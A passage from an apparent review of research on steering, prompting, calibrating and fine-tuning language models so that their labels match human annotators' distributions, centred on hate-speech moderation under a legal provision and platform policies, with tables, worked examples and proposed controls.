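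Answering Yes at a more accurate rate wouldn't guarantee that a model chooses the right posts. The right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, but average AUC fell slightly, from 0.868 to 0.864. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on how readily the model answers Yes. For Mistral-7B, accuracy rose by 0.8 points while AUC dropped from 0.858 to 0.787. The researchers probably calculated AUC from the models' stated confidence, which would make it a rough measure. But the results suggest that the definitions mostly changed how readily the models answered Yes and did little to help them tell positive texts from negative ones.

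A developer who puts section 318 in the prompt can therefore expect fewer Yes answers than with YouTube's policy. The model's Yes answers may still outnumber lawyers', or be for different posts.

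## Do more feedback, other steering methods or training bring the match closer?

A definition in the prompt gives a model the source's rule, but not how often the source finds violations. Researchers have tried to get closer to human label distributions with more elaborate steering and with training. Some of these methods use only a description, such as the name of a value. Others use a few labeled examples, and those that train or calibrate a model usually use the source's actual label proportions. Matching the distribution is easier when the model is given these proportions, so we need to know what information each method used before we compare distances.

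### Steering from a description

VISPA, short for Value-Integrated Steering for Pluralistic Alignment, works from descriptions of 31 values, such as fairness, tradition and karma. To answer a question, it takes these steps:

1. A separate language model scores how relevant each value is to the question, and the method keeps the top six.
2. For each of the six values, the method steers a small open model towards that value and has it write a comment on the question.
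3. A main model, which can be a different one, uses the comments to answer, and the method merges the resulting distributions into one.

To find the direction for a value, the developers had a language model write pairs of texts about the same situation, one expressing the value and one opposing it. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for the two kinds of text and used its weights as the direction. Steering adds just enough of this direction for the classifier to give a high probability that the value is present. The strength therefore varies with the question, whereas Luo and colleagues added the same vector to every post.

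The developers compared VISPA with Modular Pluralism (Feng and colleagues, 2024) and Ethos. In Modular Pluralism, a pool of models writes the comments, each fine-tuned to represent a different community. Ethos prompts a single model to play several personas. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from human answers across seven main models, with Llama 3 8B as the steered model. Both datasets are health-related versions of the originals, so the distances aren't comparable with those of Luo and colleagues.

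| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | MoralChoice |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.369 | 0.302 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.318 | 0.218 |
| Ethos | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| VISPA | 0.254 | 0.202 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, VISPA came closer to the human answers than Modular Pluralism with all seven main models, though only barely with ChatGPT (0.271 against 0.274). On MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, VISPA's lead came from the three Llama models. With the other four, the two methods differed by less than 0.01, which is within VISPA's confidence intervals of about ±0.03.

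Ethos does nearly as well as VISPA on GlobalOpinionQA, and better with four of the seven main models. Both Ethos and Modular Pluralism beat VISPA on this dataset with Gemma-3-12B, one of two newer main models the developers also tested. So most of the improvement doesn't require changing the activations.

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing relevant values either. The developers repeated the test on six of the main models with six values picked at random for each question. Averaged over both datasets, the distance was 0.338 for the main models alone, 0.272 with random values and 0.226 with relevant ones, so random values gave about 60% of the improvement. This is probably partly because merging six different answers spreads out an overconfident distribution, whatever values produced them.

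A closer distribution also didn't mean the models applied values better. *VISPA* tests whether a model can tell if a stated value supports or opposes an action, which resembles applying a definition to a post. Three of the seven main models did much better without the VISPA method. Llama 3 8B, for example, was right 68% of the time without it and 53% with it.

### When steering moves the wrong values

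VISPA writes a separate comment for each value because adding several directions at once makes the output unstable. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* attributes this instability to overlap between the directions. The researchers asked models questions about climate change and steered their answers towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. In one model, the overlap between most kinds of directions was 0.70 to 0.85, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

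If two directions overlap by 0.7, adding one unit of "social justice" also adds 0.7 units of "economics". To cancel this, the researchers add more of the first direction and subtract some of the second. In this example, they would add 1.96 units of social justice and subtract 1.37 of economics:

social justice: 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1

economics: 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0

For more than two values, they get the amounts by inverting the table of all the overlaps (the Gram matrix).

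Another language model then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which emphasized a given value more. If steering had no effect, the steered answer would win 50% of the time. The net steering effect is how often the steered answer wins on the intended value minus how often it wins on the other three.

| Steering | Wins on intended value | Wins on other values | Net effect, in points |
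|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

Most of the gain came from less emphasis on the other values, since emphasis on the intended one rose by only 1.6 points. A plain instruction to emphasise the value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from that of the corrected vectors. Together, the instruction and the corrected vectors had a net effect of 27.7 points, so the vectors can add to the effect of a prompt. These results are for a model with 3 billion parameters; on one with 8 billion, the correction raised the net effect of the same kind of vector from only 1.0 to 3.4 points.

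This correction could help with hate speech, since it would remove what the vectors for section 318 and YouTube's policy have in common. But it can't add information that a vector lacks. With another kind of vector, corrected steering towards social justice had a net effect of −5.4 points, because the other values gained more emphasis than social justice did. If the section 318 vector doesn't encode which groups the law protects, removing what it shares with YouTube's vector may leave mostly noise. A high net effect also wouldn't show that the label rates match, because it measures only which answer emphasises a value more.

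### Can we predict whether steering will work?

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or sounding like a caring friend. They used 50 prompts and up to 45 steering strengths, which gave 1.4 million answers. A language model classified each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense).

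Only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and how the researchers built the vector. These figures seem to include every steering strength they tried, including those far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the best strength varied widely between concepts, and less between prompts.

Trying every steering strength takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering by comparing the model's activations with and without it over the first few tokens of an answer. The classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.8 for concepts it had seen in training and about 0.7 for new ones. When the classifier chose which strengths to try, they found a working strength 98% as often as with an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

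This saves little when the answer is a one-word label, because the first token is the whole answer. The variation between prompts matters more. A vector added at one strength to every post may leave some labels unchanged and turn other answers into nonsense, and Luo and colleagues found more nonsensical output after steering. Steering can also be "successful" without getting the label proportions right. If the target concept were a strict moderator, for example, a model that answered Yes to every post might count as a success.

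### A few examples

A model can learn more about a source from examples than from a description, because examples show how the source applies its rule. Examples worked better than steering vectors in Luo and colleagues' hate speech test and helped GPT-4 with book ratings in Meister and colleagues' survey tests.

Ni and colleagues found that the benefit of adding examples to the prompt depends on the task. On each dataset, they compared prompts with and without five examples for 15 combinations of model size and reasoning method. The table shows how often the examples brought the model's stated percentages closer to the annotators' proportions on randomly chosen items.

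| Dataset | Examples helped |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 of 15 |
| Positive emotions | 9 of 15 |
| Negative emotions | 8 of 15 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 2 of 15 |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 0 of 15 |

The examples may have failed on chatbot preferences because knowing which of two replies people preferred doesn't help much in predicting their choice between two others. Hateful posts have more in common with each other. Even for hate speech, the examples helped in only 8 of 15 cases on items where annotators were closely divided.

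Ni and colleagues always used two items that annotators agreed were positive, two that they agreed were negative, and one on which they disagreed. These examples show the model what clear and divided items look like, but not how common each kind is. If only 4.5% of posts violate a rule, a representative set of five examples would usually contain no violation at all. A developer therefore has to choose between showing the model what a violation looks like and showing it how rare violations are.

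### Training a model on the right proportions

The simplest way to convey the proportions is to write them in the prompt. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 39 occupations. They prompted four small models 100 times to write about a nurse, for example, and counted how often the nurse was a man or a woman. The target was either the real share from official statistics or an even split. They also tested even splits among five racial groups and among positive, negative and neutral descriptions.

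Stating the target in the prompt made the average error larger for all four models. This isn't surprising, because the model can't see what it wrote in other runs. To produce 90% men over 100 runs, it would have to give "man" a probability of 90% in every run, and Arabi and colleagues found that models do this badly even for a coin toss.

Jiang and colleagues instead train the model to make the random choice first and write the text afterwards. They add a new token to its vocabulary for each attribute, such as one for "male" and one for "female", and call these steering tokens. The model produces one of these tokens before its answer. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

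total loss = KL(target shares, steering token probabilities) + preference loss

The first term is zero when the token probabilities equal the target shares. The preference loss uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which labels whole examples as desirable or undesirable. This loss is meant to make sure a story about a woman follows the "female" token. But the undesirable examples are matching pairs too, such as the "male" token followed by a story about a man, so it isn't clear how they teach the model to keep token and text consistent.

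The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on texts in the right proportions. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For DPO, they used the same pairs of desirable and undesirable examples but no KL term. The table shows the average difference between an attribute's target and actual shares across all six tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
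|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target given | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| KL term and preference loss | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

DPO did worse than no training. In the tests with an even gender split, its error was 0.500 for every model, meaning that each model gave all 100 people in an occupation the same gender. The KL method worked best on average, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved 73% to 87% of the same improvement and did better than the KL method for Llama 3.1 8B on the even gender split. Most of the gain seems to come from training data in the right proportions, with a smaller amount from the KL method's loss.

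Some of the remaining error is sampling noise. With 100 samples, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.04 on the even split for British occupations, where the KL method's error with Qwen2.5 7B was 0.046. But the averages also hide some larger errors. The error measure equals total variation distance when there are two attributes but is only two fifths of it when there are five, so the same model's error of 0.111 for race is a total variation distance of 0.28.

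A developer could apply this method to hate speech by using the labels themselves as steering tokens and dropping the preference loss, since no text follows the label. Choosing the target is harder, because if it is 4.5% Yes for every post, a model can reach a KL loss of zero by giving each post a 4.5% probability of Yes, regardless of its content. To learn which posts the source would flag, the model needs a separate target for each post, which requires annotators.

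### Calibrating instead of retraining

Bisharat and colleagues had such targets because five annotators had graded the severity of each Instagram comment, which gave the proportion who chose each grade. They wanted to know how much of the benefit of training on these proportions a developer could get by adjusting a finished model instead. They trained one model on the majority labels and an otherwise identical one on the proportions.

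They then adjusted the majority-label model in several ways. The simplest, temperature scaling, changes only the temperature. A more flexible adjustment, which they call a calibration map, takes the logarithms of the model's three probabilities, computes a weighted sum of them plus a constant for each label, and converts the results back into probabilities. The map's 12 parameters (nine weights and three constants) are the same for every comment.

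| Model | Total variation distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.263 | 0.182 |
| Same, with a map fitted to majority labels | 0.237 | 0.164 |
| Same, with a map fitted to annotators' proportions | 0.233 | 0.144 |
| Trained on annotators' proportions | 0.233 | 0.155 |
| Same, with a map fitted to annotators' proportions | 0.228 | 0.137 |

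The 12-parameter map matches full training on the proportions when measured by total variation distance, and does slightly better on the Brier score. Combining the two works slightly better than either alone. About 90% of the total improvement in distance, from 0.318 to 0.237, comes from correcting overconfidence, which requires no information about how annotators split.

A platform can fit the map with one label per comment instead of five, which gave almost the same Brier score (0.146). One annotator's label is weak evidence of how the others would grade that comment. But over thousands of comments, individual labels show how often annotators disagree with the model's top answer, which is what the map has to learn.

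The map's advantage over temperature scaling may be specific to these comments. It had no advantage on a dataset of ironic texts and did slightly worse on a dataset of abuse towards chatbots. Temperature scaling improved the match on all three datasets, and training on the proportions improved it a little further.

### Small trained models and large prompted ones

The models in this study use DeBERTa-v3-base. For comparison, Bisharat and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than a hundred times larger than DeBERTa-v3-base, with the annotators' instructions and one example comment for each level of severity. The DeBERTa model trained on the proportions had a macro-F1 of 0.70 against the majority labels, compared with 0.61 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. A single annotator had a macro-F1 of 0.53 against the majority of the other four.

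The small model was trained on thousands of comments labeled by the same group of annotators, so it can learn where they draw the line between mild and moderate. The prompted models have to infer that line from the instructions. The comparison shows the value of the labels more than a weakness in large models, and the researchers didn't test a large model with the same training.

Ni and colleagues likewise trained two small models, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. They conclude that the disagreement in their datasets is systematic enough to predict. But they warn that this kind of training needs thousands of items with several labels each, which most projects don't have.

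### New posts and new sources

Calibration and training carry over to new posts from the same source. Bisharat and colleagues tested their models only on comments from Instagram threads that were not in the training data. When they also hid one of each comment's five labels and checked the predictions against it, the model trained on proportions kept its small advantage. On the 487 severe comments, however, it did no better than the calibrated model. This matters for hate speech under a strict law, where violations would also be rare.

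Jiang and colleagues' main test is less demanding. It seems to train and test on the same 39 occupations, with reworded prompts. A model that has learned the share of women among nurses only has to recognise that a reworded prompt is also about nurses.

Calibration can bring a model's label proportions closer to its source's without making the model better at distinguishing posts the source would label differently. A calibration map makes the same adjustment to any two posts with the same predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of Yes to both an insult to veterans and a call to kill members of a religious group. Under section 318, only the second could be a violation. Calibration could lower both probabilities to 5% and bring the overall label rate close to the lawyers', but it can't separate the two posts. In the Instagram data, calibration raised the weak correlation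 between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement only from 0.12 to 0.14.

A single trained model also can't follow two sources that disagree. In the irony dataset, Bisharat and colleagues trained a model on the pooled proportions of men and women. It matched both groups slightly better than a calibrated majority-label model did, but it still matched women less closely than men, by the same amount as the majority-label model. The model gives one distribution per text, so it can't move towards the women's labels where they differ from the men's.

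Descriptions have the advantage here, because a developer can replace one definition with another without collecting new labels. A developer could also put section 318 in the prompt and then calibrate the output on labels from lawyers. Setting the overall violation rate this way takes fairly few labels. The law students' first 488 labels, which included 22 violations, are enough to estimate the rate at roughly 3% to 7%. Teaching a model which posts the students would flag takes many more labels.

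Researchers could test whether such a model follows the definition or has only learned the proportions by calibrating it on labels made under YouTube's policy, then replacing the policy in the prompt with section 318 and leaving the calibration unchanged. If the model's labels moved to the lawyers' rate and to the posts the lawyers flagged, it would be following the definition. If the rate stayed near YouTube's, the model would have learned only how often moderators say Yes. The moderators and lawyers would have to label the same posts, but a few hundred with enough violations of each rule would be a good start.

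## What can a match in label distributions show, and what can it not?

Suppose a developer steers a model towards section 318, and it then flags exactly as many posts as lawyers do. The model may now distinguish advocating genocide from other insults, or it may have reached the same rate by becoming less likely to answer Yes whatever the post says.

### One number can set the rate

To see how this works, we can convert the model's probability of Yes, p, into log-odds:

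log-odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 10% has −2.2. If steering adds the same number b to the log-odds of Yes for every post, the ranking of the posts by their probability of Yes stays the same.

As b increases, the average probability of Yes rises smoothly from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so exactly one value of b produces each rate in between. If we instead count each post's most probable answer, the rate of Yes rises in steps as one post after another crosses 50%. Some value of b still produces each step, unless several posts have the same log-odds and so cross 50% together.

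In this invented example, the model can answer only Yes or No. The last three columns show its probability of Yes.

| Post | Lawyers, section 318 | Moderators, YouTube's policy | Unsteered | b = −0.69 | b = −1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Veterans are vermin" | No | Yes | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| "Immigrants are parasites" | No | Yes | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| A politely worded call to kill all members of a religion | Yes | Yes | 75% | 60% | 33% |
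| "They should all go home" | No | No | 60% | 43% | 20% |
| "Happy birthday, Grandma!" | No | No | 5% | 3% | 1% |

With b = −0.69, the model flags the same three posts as YouTube's moderators. With b = −1.79, it flags one post in five, as the lawyers do, but it flags the insult to veterans instead of the call to kill. No value of b can correct this, because the call to kill ranks third and any b that flags it also flags both insults.

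Researchers can detect this problem with the AUC, the probability that the model rates a violation above a harmless post. Under section 318, the model rates the call to kill above two of the four other posts, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, for any value of b. Researchers can therefore check whether steering raises the AUC, measured against the source's own labels. If the rate improves but the AUC stays the same, steering has probably only moved the threshold.

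Matching the label distribution on each post is stronger evidence than matching the overall rates. A constant shift can produce such a match only if the model's log-odds were already off by the same amount on every post. But even agreement on every post doesn't show that steering conveyed the definition. In the example, the unsteered model already ranked the posts in an order that fit YouTube's policy, so steering only had to move the threshold. Wu and Bodhwani add that matching how often people give each answer doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons.

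### How close are steering vectors to a constant shift?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a constant shift from the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a weighted sum of the model's activations gives the log-odds that a concept is present. Adding a fixed vector to the activations then adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever the input:

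new log-odds = old log-odds + a × m

Here m is the steering strength and a is a constant that depends on the vector, so a × m takes the place of b. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in the model's prior belief, meaning its belief before it considers the evidence in the prompt. For hate speech, such a vector would act like telling the model how common violations are, but not what counts as one.

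They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking whether it would make statements typical of five personas, such as a narcissist. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. Their formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths they hadn't used to fit it.

The answer that fitted the persona was No for half of the statements, so the shift was towards the persona, not the word "Yes". In Luo and colleagues' hate speech prompt, Yes always means that the post violates the policy, so a constant shift towards "this is a violation" would be a constant shift towards Yes.

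The formula fits averages better than individual answers, and it fails when steering is too strong. Bigelow and colleagues also tested only concepts with two values and only one way of building vectors, which didn't use SAEs. An SAE normally turns features back into activations linearly, so a constant change in the features produces a constant change in the activations. But the SAE's reconstruction error varies from post to post.

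An average shift can hide large differences between individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers and measured how far the log-odds between the answers moved. The average moved in the intended direction, but the shift was not constant across the questions in a set, and about a third of the questions moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% in one set to 50% in another.

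*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that part of this variation comes from the form of the answer. On some sets of questions, a vector worked better when the intended answer was Yes than when it was No, even though the researchers had balanced the two when they built it. A vector meant to convey a policy could likewise directly change the probability of the word "Yes".

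*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) argues that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. Braun found that a vector worked more reliably when the activation differences used to compute it pointed in similar directions. Luo and colleagues could check whether the 50 differences used for each of their vectors do.

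Real vectors don't move every post equally, so they can change the ranking. They could in principle improve it, but they could also make it worse. If a third of the posts move the wrong way for reasons unrelated to section 318, many labels will change without bringing the model's labels any closer to the lawyers'.

### Why a mismatch doesn't prove that the model ignored its source

A model can rank every violation above every harmless post and still flag 40% of posts when lawyers flag 2%. A developer could correct this rate just by choosing a suitable b.

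The way researchers obtain the answers can also cause a mismatch. When researchers steered GPT-4 towards the same groups as the survey respondents, its token probabilities were more than twice as far from the respondents' answers as the percentages it stated. Luo and colleagues count invalid answers as Unsure, so a model that starts its reply with the wrong word appears to disagree with the lawyers. If only three annotators labeled each post, even a perfect model will be some distance from their votes because of the noise floor.

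Pooled labels can also make a correct model look wrong. In the 2023 dataset, if most students considered a post a violation, one student was enough to add section 318 to the definitions the post was labelled as breaking. Suppose three students read a post that breaks only a platform's policy, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking section 318. At least one will do so 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A model that applied section 318 correctly would seem to miss a violation on more than a quarter of such posts. If at least two students had to tick section 318, this would happen on only about 3% of them.

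The vector may also be the problem. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, one of the models Bigelow and colleagues tried. They suggest that the model may represent the concepts non-linearly, that their method may have built poor vectors, or that the model may lack the concepts. In the first two cases, a prompt could still work where the vector fails.

### Comparing every steered model with every source

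If a model follows its source, its label distribution should be closer to that source's than to any other's. The published results for Llama show why researchers should check this. They imply that Llama answered Yes for 136 of the 709 test posts with the section 318 vector and 137 with the vector for Reddit's policy, or about 19% in both cases. If lawyers would flag 2% of these posts under section 318 and Reddit's moderators would flag 10% (both numbers are invented), Llama's distribution would be closer to the moderators' even with the section 318 vector.

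| Model steered towards | Posts flagged | Gap to the lawyers' 2% | Gap to the moderators' 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 318 | 19% | 17 points | 9 points |
| Reddit's policy | 19% | 17 points | 9 points |

The model steered towards Reddit's policy and the model steered towards section 318 are both closer to Reddit's moderators than to the lawyers, and by the same amount, so the choice of source made no difference to the rate. A researcher who looked only at the model steered towards Reddit's policy might conclude that steering had worked.

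Overall rates can also make this test too strict. A different pair of models might apply their definitions correctly but also flag the same 15 harmless posts out of 100. They would flag 17 posts under section 318 and 25 under Reddit's policy, so both rates would be closer to the moderators' 10%.

Counting the posts whose labels differ within each pair distinguishes the two pairs. Suppose the moderators flag the lawyers' two posts and eight others. Each model that flags 19 posts flags the lawyers' two, five of the other eight, and 12 harmless ones.

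| Model | Labels that differ from the lawyers' | Labels that differ from the moderators' |
|---|---|---|
| Section 318, flags 19 posts | 17 | 15 |
| Reddit's policy, flags the same 19 posts | 17 | 15 |
| Section 318, correct except for 15 false alarms | 15 | 23 |
| Reddit's policy, correct except for the same 15 false alarms | 23 | 15 |

The models with 15 false alarms now pass because each is eight labels closer to its own source. The models that flag the same 19 posts fail because one of them is closer to the wrong source. Two models with identical labels cannot both pass.

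Different models could still pass by luck. If each of two models is equally likely to land closer to either source, both will pass one time in four. With five sources, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, if each of five models is equally likely to land closest to any source, all five will pass one time in 3,125. But the test is informative only if the sources' labels differ, and the labels for nine of the eleven definitions in the dataset differ only by protected group. A comparison between section 318 and one platform's policy is therefore more informative than a comparison between two platforms.

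Posts on which the sources agree are also useful. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that steering leave answers largely unchanged on questions where human groups hardly differ. If Llama flagged a harmless post with YouTube's vector but not with Reddit's, the sources' definitions couldn't explain the difference.

Comparing each model with every source can also reveal side effects of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger. Researchers could detect similar effects with the spillover measure, but it scores emphasis rather than agreement with human labels.

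### Controls

A model may end up closest to its own source for reasons unrelated to what the feedback means. Researchers can test for several of these, though Luo and colleagues report none of the following controls:

- Random vector: any large change to the activations may disrupt the output and reduce the number of Yes answers. Researchers can shuffle an SAE vector's values among its features, which preserves its size. If the real vector brings the model closer to the source than 19 shuffled ones do, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 20.
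- Shuffled feedback: researchers can attach each annotator's comment to a different post before they build the vector. If the vector works just as well, it didn't depend on what the annotator wrote about each post. A definition is the same for every post, so there they could change its content instead, for example by adding veterans to section 318. Only the labels for posts about veterans should then change.
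- Unrelated definition: a policy on spam of about the same length shows how much of the effect comes from having any policy in the prompt.
- Reversed question: researchers can ask whether the post complies with the policy. If a vector makes the model less likely to see a violation, it should now produce more Yes answers. If it only suppresses the word "Yes", it should produce fewer.
- Held-out annotators: because some b matches almost any rate, developers who tune the steering strength on the labels they use for scoring will usually find a match. They should tune on some posts and annotators and score on others. The distance between the two groups of annotators also shows how closely people match each other.
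- Repeated runs: Luo and colleagues would get the same labels if they ran the same vector again, so they need new vectors built from different posts.

How much a vector varies between repeated runs depends on how many posts it is built from. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Luo and colleagues used a different kind of vector and built it from 50 posts, which is between these ranges. A vector for a definition doesn't need posts with written comments, so Luo and colleagues could build vectors from many sets of 50 drawn from their 1,300 training posts and measure how much the labels vary.

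### Should a model reproduce disagreement?

Suppose a steered model passes all these tests and divides its answers on each post exactly as the annotators did. Whether this is desirable depends on what the annotators were doing.

If the annotators were applying a rule, as in prescriptive annotation, the model should give the answer that the rule requires. Suppose three lawyers read a post under section 318 and one answers Yes because of a misreading. A model that reproduces their votes will answer Yes a third of the time, so two people who post the same sentence could get different verdicts. Copying the annotators' mistakes adds both false positives and false negatives. Luo and colleagues warn that a false positive could bring more severe consequences than someone deserves, while a false negative could contribute to violence.

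Lawyers may also disagree because the section is unclear, but a court still has to reach a verdict. A model could output one answer and a separate warning that lawyers would probably disagree, so that a moderator knows to look at the post. Muhumuza and colleagues similarly recommend flagging posts with high disagreement for human review.

If the annotators were giving their own views, the researcher wants the spread of their labels. For example, if 60% of a platform's users say Yes when asked whether it should remove jokes about religion, a model that always answers Yes leaves out the views of the other 40%.

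The dispute is mostly about tasks that mix the two, such as moderating posts under a policy that leaves room for judgement. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that taking a majority vote treats a contested judgement as fact and ignores annotators with a different threshold for harm. They cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who argue that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a post targets are a minority of the annotators. If ten people read a post containing a coded insult against Muslims, and only the one Muslim annotator recognises it, the majority label is No, and a model trained on that label learns to label the insult harmless.

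But a model that reproduced the label distribution would answer Yes only 10% of the time, giving this annotator little influence. Gordon and colleagues (2022) propose jury learning, in which the developer decides how much weight each demographic group gets. If Muslims made up half the jury and voted the same way as this annotator, the share of Yes votes would rise to 50%. The model would then represent the minority better, but it would no longer match the distribution of the original ten votes.

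Muhumuza and colleagues also want platforms to recruit annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. They acknowledge that the work exposes these annotators to repeated slurs and threats against their own group. At a minimum, they want fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental-health support.

A model can agree with minority annotators at about the right rate without representing their views. On HateXplain posts where the annotators split two to one, Muhumuza and colleagues' model A chose the minority label 29% of the time. This is only slightly below the 33% expected from a model that reproduced the votes exactly, though they interpret it as a sign that model A sides with the majority. Model A learned only from majority labels, so its agreement with the minority probably comes from its errors in predicting the majority. On 13% of these posts, it chose a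 label that none of the three annotators had given.

One objection to reproducing disagreement is that it also preserves prejudice. If three annotators in ten see nothing wrong with calling immigrants parasites, a model that matches their votes will label the insult acceptable 30% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani reply that describing people's opinions doesn't settle what a system should do about them. A platform can record that 30% of annotators accept the insult and still remove the post.

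This reply also limits the case for minority judgements. The votes can't show whether a lone dissenter recognised a coded insult or is prejudiced, so the platform has to use other grounds, such as who the policy is meant to protect, to decide whose judgement counts. After that, it is no longer aiming for a close match with all the annotators' votes.

Another objection is that a dissenting vote may just be noise, and three votes per post can't rule that out. Wu and Bodhwani suggest using repeated judgements from the same people to separate disagreement between people from changes of mind. Suppose ten annotators label a post, three of them say No, and all ten label it again a month later. If every No were a slip that each annotator makes 30% of the time, the same three would all say No again only about 3% of the time (0.3³). If all three do say No again, they probably hold a different view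 or consistently read the guideline differently, and researchers would have to ask them which.
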